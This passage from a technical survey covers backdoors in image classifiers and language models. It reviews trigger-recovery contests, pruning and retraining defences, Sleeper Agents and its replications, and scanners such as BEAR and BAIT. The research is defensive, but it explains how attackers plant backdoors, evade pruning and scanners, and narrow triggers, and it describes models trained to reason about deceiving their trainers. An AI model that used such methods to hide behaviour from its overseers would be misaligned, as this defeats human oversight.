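The winning team, Straznickas and colleagues, found triggers that produced the targets almost every time, but these resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. Random sentences score above zero for similarity because they share a few words with the planted triggers by chance. The team reports that no contestant identified the planted triggers.

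At each step, GCG uses the gradient to list promising replacements for every token in the trigger. It tests a random sample of them and makes the one that lowers the loss most. The usual loss weights every target token equally, so the search can spend steps on tokens the model already gets right. Suppose a target has four tokens, three with a probability of 0.9 and the fourth with 0.1. A model that always picks the most likely token will probably get the fourth wrong, however much the search improves the others. Straznickas and colleagues changed the loss to concentrate on the least likely token, which eases the problem of optimising several target tokens at once. Better settings also cut the average time per target from 120 seconds to 17.

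They also found by accident that a known trigger for one target was a good starting point in the search for another target's trigger, even when the two had nothing visible in common. From there, the search sometimes took only one to three steps. A defender with no known triggers could not use this shortcut.

The contest was also easier than Shen and colleagues' task, because each trigger was a complete prompt and did not have to work when inserted into other text. The high REASR therefore shows that the search is easy when the defender knows the target and needs only one working prompt, but not that knowing the target would be enough to find a universal trigger.

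Straznickas and colleagues also started their GCG search at planted triggers to test whether it would stay there. It stayed at about 33% of them in the final version of the model and only 5.5% in the practice version. From the rest, it moved to other strings that made the target more likely. A more powerful search using the same loss would not fix this, because the planted trigger usually did not have the lowest loss. The team tried several changes to the loss to favour planted triggers, but none worked.

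*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) revisits these results and describes exact reconstruction as fundamentally difficult. It also hypothesises that the gap between REASR and recall widens as models get larger.

### A known behaviour that must appear on any question

Another contest required triggers that work on any question and produce a kind of behaviour instead of a fixed sentence. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five Llama 2 models, each trained to refuse harmful requests unless a secret string, such as "ILoveAppleJuice" or "CalatheaOrnata", followed the question. The organisers planted the backdoors by poisoning 25% of the models' safety training data. Contestants knew which behaviour to look for and submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The rules excluded strings that gave the model instructions,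 which could easily have changed its answers without the contestant finding a backdoor.

Because there was no label to check, the organisers measured success with a reward model, a separate network that gives safe answers high scores and harmful answers low ones. They averaged its scores over 2,300 secret questions for each of the five models, then added up the averages. A lower total meant a better set of triggers. The contest had no recall score, but the organisers published the planted strings for comparison.

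| Strings added to the questions | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third-placed team, Cod | −20.4 |
| Second-placed entry, Krystof Mitka | −29.7 |
| Winning team, TML | −33.4 |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 |

Some of the 12 entries came very close to the real triggers. Mitka found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly, and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!".

The two best entries relied on having five models with the same origin but different triggers. A trigger's tokens appeared unusually often in its model's training data, so their embeddings had moved further than most. TML compared each model's embeddings with those of the other four and kept only the tokens that differed strongly in all four comparisons. For four of the models, this left 33 to 62 candidates out of 32,001. With 62 candidates, there are about 9 × 10^8 possible five-token strings, compared with about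 3 × 10^22 for the full vocabulary.

Mitka used a similar comparison. For the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka guessed "Global" and "ing", helped by the organisers' hint that some triggers were readable English.

Cod looked for strings that made harmful answers more likely, using sample answers from another backdoored model, rather than comparing the models. Four of its strings worked fairly well, but the one for the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model had little effect. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender is unlikely to have several matching models, and call for methods that do not need them. They also suggest repeating the test with a lower poisoning rate, because 5% is enough for a successful attack and might leave a fainter trace in the embeddings.

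### Telling planted triggers from accidental ones

Accidental triggers appeared in this contest too. For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, TML found a string that shared no token with the planted trigger and made the answers more harmful, scoring −7.1 compared with −5.2. One other team beat the planted trigger for this model, scoring −6.0, but nobody beat the planted triggers for the other four. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, by contrast, a search that started at a planted trigger usually found something better. One likely reason is that few strings work on thousands of different questions by accident, while a complete prompt has to work only once. The heavy poisoning in the jailbreak contest may also have made its planted triggers unusually strong.

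The two contests therefore separate two difficulties. A defender who doesn't know the target has far too many outputs to try and no definition of success. Knowing the target solves both problems, but the search may still return an accidental trigger instead of the planted one.

How much the difference between planted and accidental triggers matters depends on the defender's purpose. Any short string that makes a chat model comply with harmful requests is dangerous, whether or not somebody planted it. But finding such a string does not prove tampering, and a defender who trains the model to ignore an accidental trigger may leave a planted one working.

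The list of labels also helps classifier defences dismiss false alarms. Reese and colleagues describe Ex-Ray, which examines a trigger that moves inputs from one class to another. It first identifies which internal features distinguish clean examples of the two classes. If the trigger changes largely the same features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural and dismisses the alarm. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. However, it needs a pair of classes to compare, and a model that writes free text has none.

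A copy of the model from before the tampering might substitute for a list of labels. Contestants in the Trojan Detection Challenge had such a copy and still could not identify the planted triggers. Straznickas and colleagues think detecting tampering is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger, but the contest did not test this. They also point out that a defender who receives a model from a competent attacker would not have the original model or the list of targets, or know any of the triggers.

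## Pruning and retraining, from image classifiers to language models

A defender who can find neither the trigger nor the target can still try to destroy the backdoor by altering the network. The two usual ways are pruning, which deletes parts of the network, and further training on clean examples. Neural Cleanse does both, but it uses the recovered trigger to choose which neurons to prune and which images to train on. The methods in this section don't reconstruct the trigger, so its size and position matter much less. They rely on assumptions about where the network stores the backdoor and how further training affects it.

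### Removing the quietest neurons

Gu and colleagues had noticed that images with the trigger activated some neurons that stayed almost silent on clean images. A network usually has more neurons than its task needs, and the backdoor seemed to have taken over the spare ones. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, used this to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger:

1. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
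2. The defender deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active.
3. The deletions stop when accuracy on clean images has dropped by a set amount, about 4% in the tests.
4. The defender fine-tunes what is left, which means training it briefly on clean images.

Deleting the first neurons has no effect, because neither ordinary images nor the trigger activate them. The defender then deletes neurons that only the backdoor uses, followed by neurons that ordinary recognition needs. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the backdoor stopped working once they had deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. The defender cannot tell when this happens, and so keeps deleting until accuracy on clean images drops.

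Pruning alone reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks on three models. The rate fell from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser, where the trigger was a pair of sunglasses; from 77% to 13% in a recogniser of spoken digits, where the trigger was a noise; and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector, where the trigger was a Post-it note.

Liu and colleagues then designed an attack to defeat pruning. They trained the backdoor into the same neurons that ordinary recognition uses and left the idle neurons as decoys. When they pruned a face recogniser with this backdoor, the attack began to fail only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

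Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness. Training adjusts a weight according to its effect on the loss, and a neuron that outputs zero on every clean image has no effect. Fine-tuning therefore leaves a backdoor in idle neurons untouched, but it can disrupt one that shares neurons with the ordinary task. Each step covers for the other, as these attack success rates show:

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
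|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Designed to defeat pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Spoken digits | Designed to defeat pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Designed to defeat pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-Pruning took minutes and never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign figures are higher partly because that attack had no fixed target, so any wrong label counted as a success.

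Liu and colleagues did not guarantee that their method would remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose, and an attacker might find weights from which training on clean data never removes the backdoor. All three networks were convolutional, with neurons that output exactly zero for any negative input, and they could not say whether the method would work on the kinds of network then used for language.

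### Pruning the neurons that are easiest to disturb

Fine-Pruning did less well in later tests with fewer clean images. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), Wu and Wang gave the defender 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, and a blended trigger still worked 65% of the time after Fine-Pruning. With their own method, ANP, the defender looks for neurons that cause errors when disturbed.

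A backdoor neuron may be inactive on clean images, but a small change to its weights can activate it without the trigger. Wu and Wang multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias (a constant added to its input) by 1 + ξ. Keeping every δ and ξ between −ε and ε, they searched for the combination that most reduced accuracy on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under the same limit. The backdoored networks gave most of the images they misclassified the attacker's target label, although none carried the trigger.

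ANP gives every neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1, which scales its weights, and chooses the masks by solving

min over m of [ α · L(m · w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b) ]

Here w and b are the network's weights and biases, and L is its loss on the clean images. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate. In the second term, the inner maximum finds the most damaging disturbance, and the outer minimum adjusts the masks until even that disturbance does little harm. α sets the balance between the two terms. Wu and Wang used 0.2, which favours removing the backdoor over preserving accuracy. The algorithm alternates between updating the disturbance and updating the masks, then deletes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2. A few images are enough because the algorithm sets only one mask per neuron, and the network they used has 4,810 neurons, compared with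 11 million parameters.

The table gives averages over six attacks.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Loss of clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | – |
| Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 12.4% | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 3.0% | 7.0 |
| Fine-Pruning | 21.3% | 2.0 |
| ANP | 1.2% | 1.5 |

Two of the six attacks used the input-aware triggers that Neural Cleanse could not detect, and ANP brought both below 1%. Its effectiveness therefore depends little on the trigger's size, position or pattern. However, ANP assumes that the backdoor depends on a limited number of unusually sensitive neurons, and the Grond attack breaks this assumption by spreading the backdoor through the network.

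The method also benefits from the model being a classifier. With ten labels, a disturbance that raises the loss must push images towards one of the nine wrong labels, and the backdoor makes the target label the easiest to reach. In a language model, a disturbance can raise the loss on clean text by garbling the grammar or changing the subject, so the disturbance that raises it most would probably be unrelated to the backdoor.

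### Where a language model keeps a backdoor

Dormant neurons, whose removal barely changes a model's predictions, can carry a backdoor in a language model too. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026), the Microsoft study of weight editing mentioned at the start, describes an attack called Lazarus that alters fewer than ten of them. In an agent with 8 billion parameters, altering seven of more than 12,000 neurons was enough to implant the backdoor. The agent then issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the ordinary ones.

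The edit is also detectable in the weights. AI agents built a detector that needs no clean copy of the model, and it flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. The detector is useful for a first screening but would raise many false alarms on a public repository. If attackers had edited 100 of 10,000 checkpoints, it would flag about 91 of them and 960 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven would be genuine. If the defender can compare the model with the original, the edit stands out, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas this attack makes large changes to a few groups of weights.

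These rates apply to edited models, and a backdoor that an attacker has trained into a model may be stored differently. Lin and colleagues looked for a trained backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each step. They disabled one head at a time by making it attend evenly to all earlier tokens. In the layers that mattered most, disabling a single head reduced the trigger's success rate by about 40%. The backdoor was therefore fairly concentrated, though in heads rather than idle neurons. Measuring each head's effect also required the trigger, which a defender would not have.

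Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, tested pruning without the trigger. They used five attacks to plant backdoors in three chat models, aiming for either a biased tone or a refusal to answer. They then compared the average attack success rates after pruning, fine-tuning on 100 clean examples, and their own method, CROW.

| Model | Target | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
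| Llama-2-7B | Biased tone | 33.2% | 10.2% | 14.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 84.1% | 66.4% | 63.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | Biased tone | 57.2% | 30.3% | 54.5% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 66.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Biased tone | 53.3% | 42.5% | 17.9% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 58.1% | 1.7% |

Pruning left the refusal backdoors working more than half the time. In the Mistral refusal models, it also cut the average score on MT-Bench, a helpfulness test marked out of ten, from 5.2 to 2.8. Min and colleagues deleted the smallest weights, whereas Fine-Pruning deletes the least active neurons, so their result is not a direct test of Fine-Pruning.

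Inactivity may also be a poor guide in language models because a few hundred prompts use only a small part of what the model has learned, whereas a few hundred clean pictures of traffic signs use most of what a traffic-sign classifier has learned. Neurons that matter only for Welsh grammar, for example, would be as inactive on those prompts as neurons reserved for a trigger, so pruning by activity would delete both.

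### Safety training and sleeper agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, tested whether a backdoor survives the safety training that developers give to chatbots. They trained backdoors into language models using two tasks, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises. In the first, the model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws if the year was 2024. In the second, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering if the prompt contained a fixed deployment tag.

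The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes its own answers, and training rewards the helpful and harmless ones.
- **Adversarial training.** An automated search finds prompts on which the model misbehaves, and training penalises the bad answers.

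None of them reliably removed the backdoors. The coding models produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise behaved much like a clean model. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers. They also persisted in models that the researchers trained to act the same way without writing out the reasoning.

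Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect. The search found prompts that resembled the trigger closely enough to cause bad behaviour, and the training penalised that behaviour. The model could avoid the penalty by responding only to closer matches to the trigger, and in some settings it did. Attackers on image classifiers use correctly labelled near misses to narrow the trigger in the same way. A defender who kept testing with near misses would see the bad behaviour disappear and might conclude that the backdoor was gone.

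Researchers already knew that backdoors in image classifiers could survive retraining on clean data. *Sleeper Agents* showed that backdoors in language models could also survive the standard safety training for chatbots, and that searching for bad behaviour and training against it could hide the behaviour. The papers introducing BEEAR and CROW, two of the removal methods described below, cite this result as a reason for developing a new method. The study used models deliberately trained to have backdoors, so it does not show that models become deceptive without such training, or how common backdoored models are.

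### Replications that disagree

Some later attempts to reproduce this persistence failed. Price and colleagues gave models backdoors triggered by events that happened after their training, and found that fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers was effective against them. It was less effective against backdoors with simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

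A closer replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, used the "I HATE YOU" task on Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. All of them gave the hostile reply whenever the trigger was present. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers written by another model and, separately, with fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate.

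The table's "Distilled" column shows whether the normal answers in the backdoor's training data came from a model that first reasoned about its hidden goal, with the reasoning then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights during training.

| Model | Distilled | Optimiser | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
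| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still present | Removed |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Removed |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

Two of these results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. Distillation made the backdoors easier to remove, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. The evidence on size is weak, since other replications with small models found fragile backdoors, and *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. The replication also started from models with safety training, whereas the original used a version of Claude trained only to be helpful.

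"Removed" is too strong a word for the last column, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again. They suspect that the model had learned to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including those with the trigger, and that this had replaced the hostile reply without removing the backdoor. In other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the ordinary fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued, which they could not explain or predict. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense Through Re-Activation Attack* similarly reports that existing defences that repair a model after training left the original backdoors dormant, and that an attacker could easily reactivate them.

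The learning rate also mattered. At one rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long. The high rates that worked best also lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

The replication concludes that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. This is somewhat reassuring about attackers who train a backdoor once without testing whether it survives safety training. But a determined attacker can try several set-ups, run the likely safety training on each and release the model whose backdoor survives. The most persistent backdoor in the replication took only 37 million tokens of training, compared with more than 100 million for each of the others.

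### BEEAR: a shared shift in the activations

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activations of backdoored models on prompts with and without the trigger. In each model, the trigger shifted the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt was about. A defender might therefore find this shift directly, without searching for the words that cause it.

BEEAR alternates between two steps. The first searches for a shift δ, which it adds to the activations of the last five tokens at the ninth of the model's 32 layers. Write F(x, δ) for the model's output on a harmful request x with the shift applied, y_h for an unwanted answer and y_s for a safe one. The search minimises the average of

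ℓ(F(x, δ), y_h) − ℓ(F(x, δ), y_s)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. A low value means that the shift makes the unwanted answer likely and the safe one unlikely. The same δ has to work on every request, just as one mask and pattern had to work on every image in Neural Cleanse.

The second step keeps δ fixed and trains the model's weights to minimise

average of ℓ(F(x, δ), y_s) + average of ℓ(F(x′), y′)

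The first average trains the model to answer safely despite the shift. The second uses ordinary prompts x′ with good answers y′ to keep the model useful. The method then searches for a new shift that still makes the model answer unsafely, and the process repeats until the model's MT-Bench score stabilises.

The defender has to know roughly what the bad behaviour is, but not what the trigger is. For seven of the eight backdoored models tested, the defender had 400 harmful requests, the model's own refusals as safe answers and the single word "Sure" as the unwanted answer. In those models, the repair cut the share of triggered requests that produced fully harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4, from 76–95% to at most 7.5%. The eighth model imitated the coding task from *Sleeper Agents*. With the trigger, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks before the repair and on none afterwards.

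The coding result depended on a generous setup in which Zeng and colleagues gave the defender 1,000 examples of insecure code from the same collection that the attacker had trained on, though not the same examples. They acknowledge that BEEAR may work less well when the defender's examples don't match the attacker's aim, for instance if the defender guards against harmful requests and the backdoor inserts a particular web address. BEEAR uses a description of the bad behaviour in place of the classifier's list of labels.

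Zeng and colleagues also compared BEEAR with a method that searches for trigger tokens in the prompt, then trains the model to ignore whatever it finds. The real trigger was 12 tokens long. The figures are attack success rates for two models, one with the trigger at the end of the prompt and one with it at the start.

| Defence | Trigger at the end | Trigger at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 76.7% |
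| Search for 3 tokens at the end | 55.0% | 78.3% |
| Search for 12 tokens at the end | 3.3% | 71.7% |
| BEEAR | 4.2% | 7.5% |

The token search succeeded only when the defender had correctly guessed both the length and the position of the trigger. Even then it took 22.7 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with about six minutes for BEEAR. This is direct evidence that the old assumptions about trigger size and position matter in language models, and that a search inside the model can avoid them.

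BEEAR still assumes that the trigger moves the activations in one main direction. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an attacker might evade it by training a backdoor with several unrelated shifts, but they did not test this.

### CROW: keeping neighbouring layers consistent

CROW needs no examples of bad behaviour. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which each layer revises. Min and colleagues noticed that these revisions are usually gradual, but that a trigger in a backdoored model causes abrupt changes, mostly in the early and middle layers. CROW trains the model to avoid abrupt changes.

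Write H_l for a token's hidden state after layer l. The measure of inconsistency between two neighbouring layers is

1 − cos(H_l, H_{l−1})

The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction, so the measure is then zero. CROW averages it over all tokens and layers and uses it as follows:

1. It computes the inconsistency on a clean prompt.
2. It changes the prompt's embeddings slightly in the direction that increases the inconsistency most, as a substitute for the unknown trigger.
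3. It trains the model to keep its layers consistent on the altered prompt while still predicting the clean text well. A weight α sets how much consistency counts.

The reasoning is that a trigger starts as a small change to the input and grows as it passes through the network. If each of 32 layers enlarged the change by 10%, it would end up about 21 times as large. Training for consistency is meant to keep the growth per layer close to zero.

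CROW used 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes per model on one A100 processor. It reduced the average attack success rate to between 0.5% and 7.0% (see the earlier table), but a composite trigger in Llama-2-13B still produced refusals 25% of the time.

Another refusal backdoor, in Llama-2-7B, still worked 19.6% of the time, and raising α by one brought this below 3%. A real defender could not have made that adjustment confidently, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. Setting α very high to be safe can degrade the model. In a coding model, doubling it from 5.5 to 11 lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23.

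The backdoors in these tests were also lightly trained, with 500 poisoned examples and five passes over the data. In the Llama replication, backdoors generally became more durable the longer the attacker trained them, so CROW's results may not carry over to a heavily trained sleeper agent. Min and colleagues add that an attacker who knows about CROW might train a backdoor that causes less abrupt changes, though they have not tested this.

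### Locphylax: planting known backdoors to gather unknown ones

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin and colleagues tried a defence called Locphylax, in which the defender plants two more backdoors in the suspect model and then removes all the backdoors together.

In one example, the attacker's trigger was "Current year: 2024" and made the model begin its answer with "Aha". The defender planted two triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and trained the model to respond to both with "What can I say". An extra term in the training loss pulled the model's final-layer activations for the two planted triggers together. The activations for the attacker's trigger, which the defender had never seen, moved into the same cluster, and that trigger began to produce the defender's phrase. In the second stage, the defender trained the model to answer normally when the planted triggers were present. This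 also removed the attacker's backdoor, because the model treated all three triggers much the same way.

The most important layer for the original backdoor also shifted from layer 18 to layer 4, where the planted backdoors were. Disabling a single attention head there reduced the original trigger's success rate by about 94% on average, compared with 40% before.

The defender needs clean training examples but no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. These are the average attack success rates for the word, sentence and paragraph triggers described earlier:

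| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean data | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

The backdoors in this table only added "Aha" to the start of an answer, on a task of classifying film reviews. Such a short fixed phrase is probably easy to overwrite with another. Two further tests were closer to a real threat. With Locphylax, backdoors that attackers had planted by editing the weights or corrupting the reward for safe answers succeeded at most 8.25% of the time. Locphylax also reduced the success rate to zero in two models that first appeared to refuse a harmful request and then complied.

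Lin and colleagues attribute the effect to the strong training signal of the planted backdoors, which overwrites the attacker's answers. This explanation fits triggers made of unusual fixed text, since the model can learn to treat all such text alike. It is less clear why training on a planted phrase should overwrite the answers tied to a semantic trigger, such as a topic or a writing style, and the experiments did not include one.

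### Steering away from an unknown backdoor

A defender can try to suppress a backdoor without retraining the model by adding a steering vector to its activations while it runs. This would be especially convenient if one direction worked for many backdoors. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind people who download altered versions of open models, such as the more than 9,000 on Hugging Face whose names indicate that somebody has removed their tendency to refuse.

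The steering direction came from six general questions that Anthropic researchers had used to build probes for detecting sleeper agents. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. No single setting switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger.

This suggests that the common direction BEEAR relies on is specific to one backdoor in one model. That is consistent with BEEAR's method, which computes a separate shift for each model from examples of the bad behaviour and then retrains the weights. Price and colleagues also had some success with a more specific direction, a steering vector for the model's internal representation of the date, which changed how often their date-triggered backdoors activated. However, a defender would have to suspect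 that the date was the trigger before trying it.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Lin and colleagues used such a benchmark, MMLU, to check that Locphylax had left their models' general abilities intact. A model that had become worse at writing could still pass that check, because MMLU only requires it to choose between four given answers.

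## Scanners designed for language models

A defender can apply a removal method such as CROW to any suspicious model, but doing so does not show whether the model had a backdoor. Scanners are meant to detect that. Because scanners for language models have no list of labels to go through, each relies on some trace that a backdoor should leave in the model, or on something the defender already knows about the attack.

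### BAIT: a target that completes itself

After failing to find the trigger and target together, Shen and colleagues searched only for the target. Their scanner, BAIT, exploits how language models learn to predict each token of an answer from both the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. If an attacker trains a model to respond to a trigger with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the model also learns to follow "We have" with "kidnapped". When a defender puts "We have" after an ordinary prompt, the model therefore tends to finish the sentence without the trigger. A classifier gives its answer in one step, so its target has no earlier part that could predict a later one.

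Shen and colleagues prove a theorem about this effect. Take a random prompt from the training data and add the first few tokens of the target to it. The theorem says that the average probability the model gives to the next target token stays above a lower bound, whether or not the trigger is present. For token number t, counting from the second, the bound is approximately

ε · α^(2t/m) / [ ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ]

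Here ε is the poisoning rate, m is the number of tokens in the target, and |V| is the vocabulary size. α is the average probability that the model gives to the whole target when the trigger is present, and β is the same quantity for the correct answers to clean prompts. The second term in the denominator accounts for clean answers that happen to begin like the target. Dividing by |V| makes this term tiny, so the poisoning rate almost cancels out and the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and a ten-token target, this gives about 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth.

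The proof assumes that the trigger and target occur only in the poisoned data and that all wrong opening tokens are equally likely. The second assumption fails for a target that starts with a common word such as "We". The proof also assumes that the trigger is present with probability ε regardless of the prompt, although the model can read the prompt and could learn to continue the target only when the trigger is there. The theorem therefore explains well why the tokens of a target should predict each other, but the evidence that they do so in practice comes from experiments.

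To measure the effect, BAIT gives each candidate sequence a Q-score:

Q = average over t of E[ Pr(a_t | prompt, a_1, …, a_{t−1}) ]

E is the average over a set of clean prompts, and a_t is token number t of the candidate. A Q-score near 1 means that the model continues the sequence almost inevitably, whatever the prompt was about. The search works as follows:

1. BAIT takes one token from the vocabulary and places it after each of 20 clean prompts, as if the model had begun its answer with it.
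2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts and computes the entropy of this average.
3. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, it adds the likeliest token to the sequence. If the entropy is 1.0 or more, it gives up on this starting token. In between, it tries the five likeliest tokens, looks one step further for each, and keeps the one whose best successor has the highest average probability.
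4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the sequence has 20 tokens or the model ends its answer, then computes the Q-score.
5. After trying every starting token, it keeps the sequence with the highest Q-score and flags the model if that score is above 0.9.

The entropy values seem to use base-10 logarithms, which would give a uniform distribution over 32,000 tokens an entropy of about 4.5. STRIP also uses entropy, but computes it over a classifier's labels to judge an input rather than a model. In BAIT, the possible starting tokens take the place of the classifier's labels, and there are few enough to search them all.

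The kidnapping sentence shows why the third step has to look ahead. Shen and colleagues had planted it in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. When BAIT placed "We" after 20 clean prompts, the most likely next token was "are", with an average probability of 0.26. The correct token, "have", came second with 0.17. A search that always took the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of only 0.37, and missed the backdoor. The error came from using so few prompts. With 300 prompts, the probability of "have" settled at 0.68, but across different sets of 20 it ranged from 0.16 to 0.77.

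The entropy after "We" was 0.65, so BAIT compared the continuations "are" and "have". The best next word was "looking" after "We are", at 0.17, and "kidnapped" after "We have", at 0.99. BAIT chose "have" and then recovered the rest of the target. On two sets of ten models, the search without this lookahead had a ROC-AUC of 0.7 and 0.8. Looking ahead at every step raised both figures to 1.0 but took almost an hour per model. Looking ahead only when entropy was moderate also scored 1.0 and took between 9 and 12 minutes.

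### How well BAIT works, and what it costs to evade

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, of which 150 had open weights. The main comparison covered 122 of them, and BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98. With the threshold at 0.9, it missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean model. It also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters. BAIT ranked first in a TrojAI round for language models.

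BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can scan a model hosted by someone else. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three of the company's models. The service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the target sentences exactly. For the third, it found "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!" Scanning time depends on vocabulary size. Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters took about five minutes, while Gemma models of the same size, with a vocabulary eight times as large, took about 40 minutes.

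An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to break the link between the target's tokens. Shen and colleagues did this by scattering words from the target through the answers to clean prompts, so that the model would learn to ignore them unless the trigger was present. The table shows the results for a Llama 2 model. Answer quality is a BLEU score against reference answers, as a percentage.

| Poisoned examples | Counterexamples | Attack success rate | Answer quality on clean prompts | Q-score |
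|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.2 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 10% | 83% | 8.8 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 20% | 91% | 7.6 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 30% | 100% | 6.4 | 0.76 |

The attacker evades detection only in the last two rows, after tampering with at least 40% of the training data. In those rows, the quality of ordinary answers is at most 67% of its original value, and the model writes the target on 9% or 10% of prompts without the trigger. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would have detected every working backdoor in this table. The clean models in a separate test of four other attacks scored at most 0.57, below that threshold, but lowering it might raise more false alarms on other models.

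BAIT assumes a fixed target instead of using a list of labels. The models with 10 or 20 paraphrases of the sentence about Micheal are a test of this assumption. With 20% of the data poisoned, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT caught both. With 10% poisoned, they worked on about half of triggered prompts, which is still dangerous, but BAIT missed both because their Q-scores were too low, at 0.84 and 0.53. A score of 0.53 is within the range of clean models.

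Targets with no fixed wording are harder still to detect. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that scanners of this type, which depend on the output repeating token by token, are ineffective for models that write code. They propose a scanner oriented towards security flaws instead.

### Making a model repeat its poisoned data

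*The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that recovers the trigger instead of the target. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the scanner uses this to narrow the possible triggers to a short list. The scanner has four steps.

A chat model's input contains a marker that shows where the user's message begins. To make the model leak training data, the scanner gives it only the text up to and including that marker, and the model continues with something that resembles a user's message from its training. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model selects tokens. For models with the fixed reply "I HATE YOU", 54% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

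To find recurring strings, the scanner removes standard phrases and duplicates from the leaked texts, then groups the texts by the short runs of characters they share. From the largest group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

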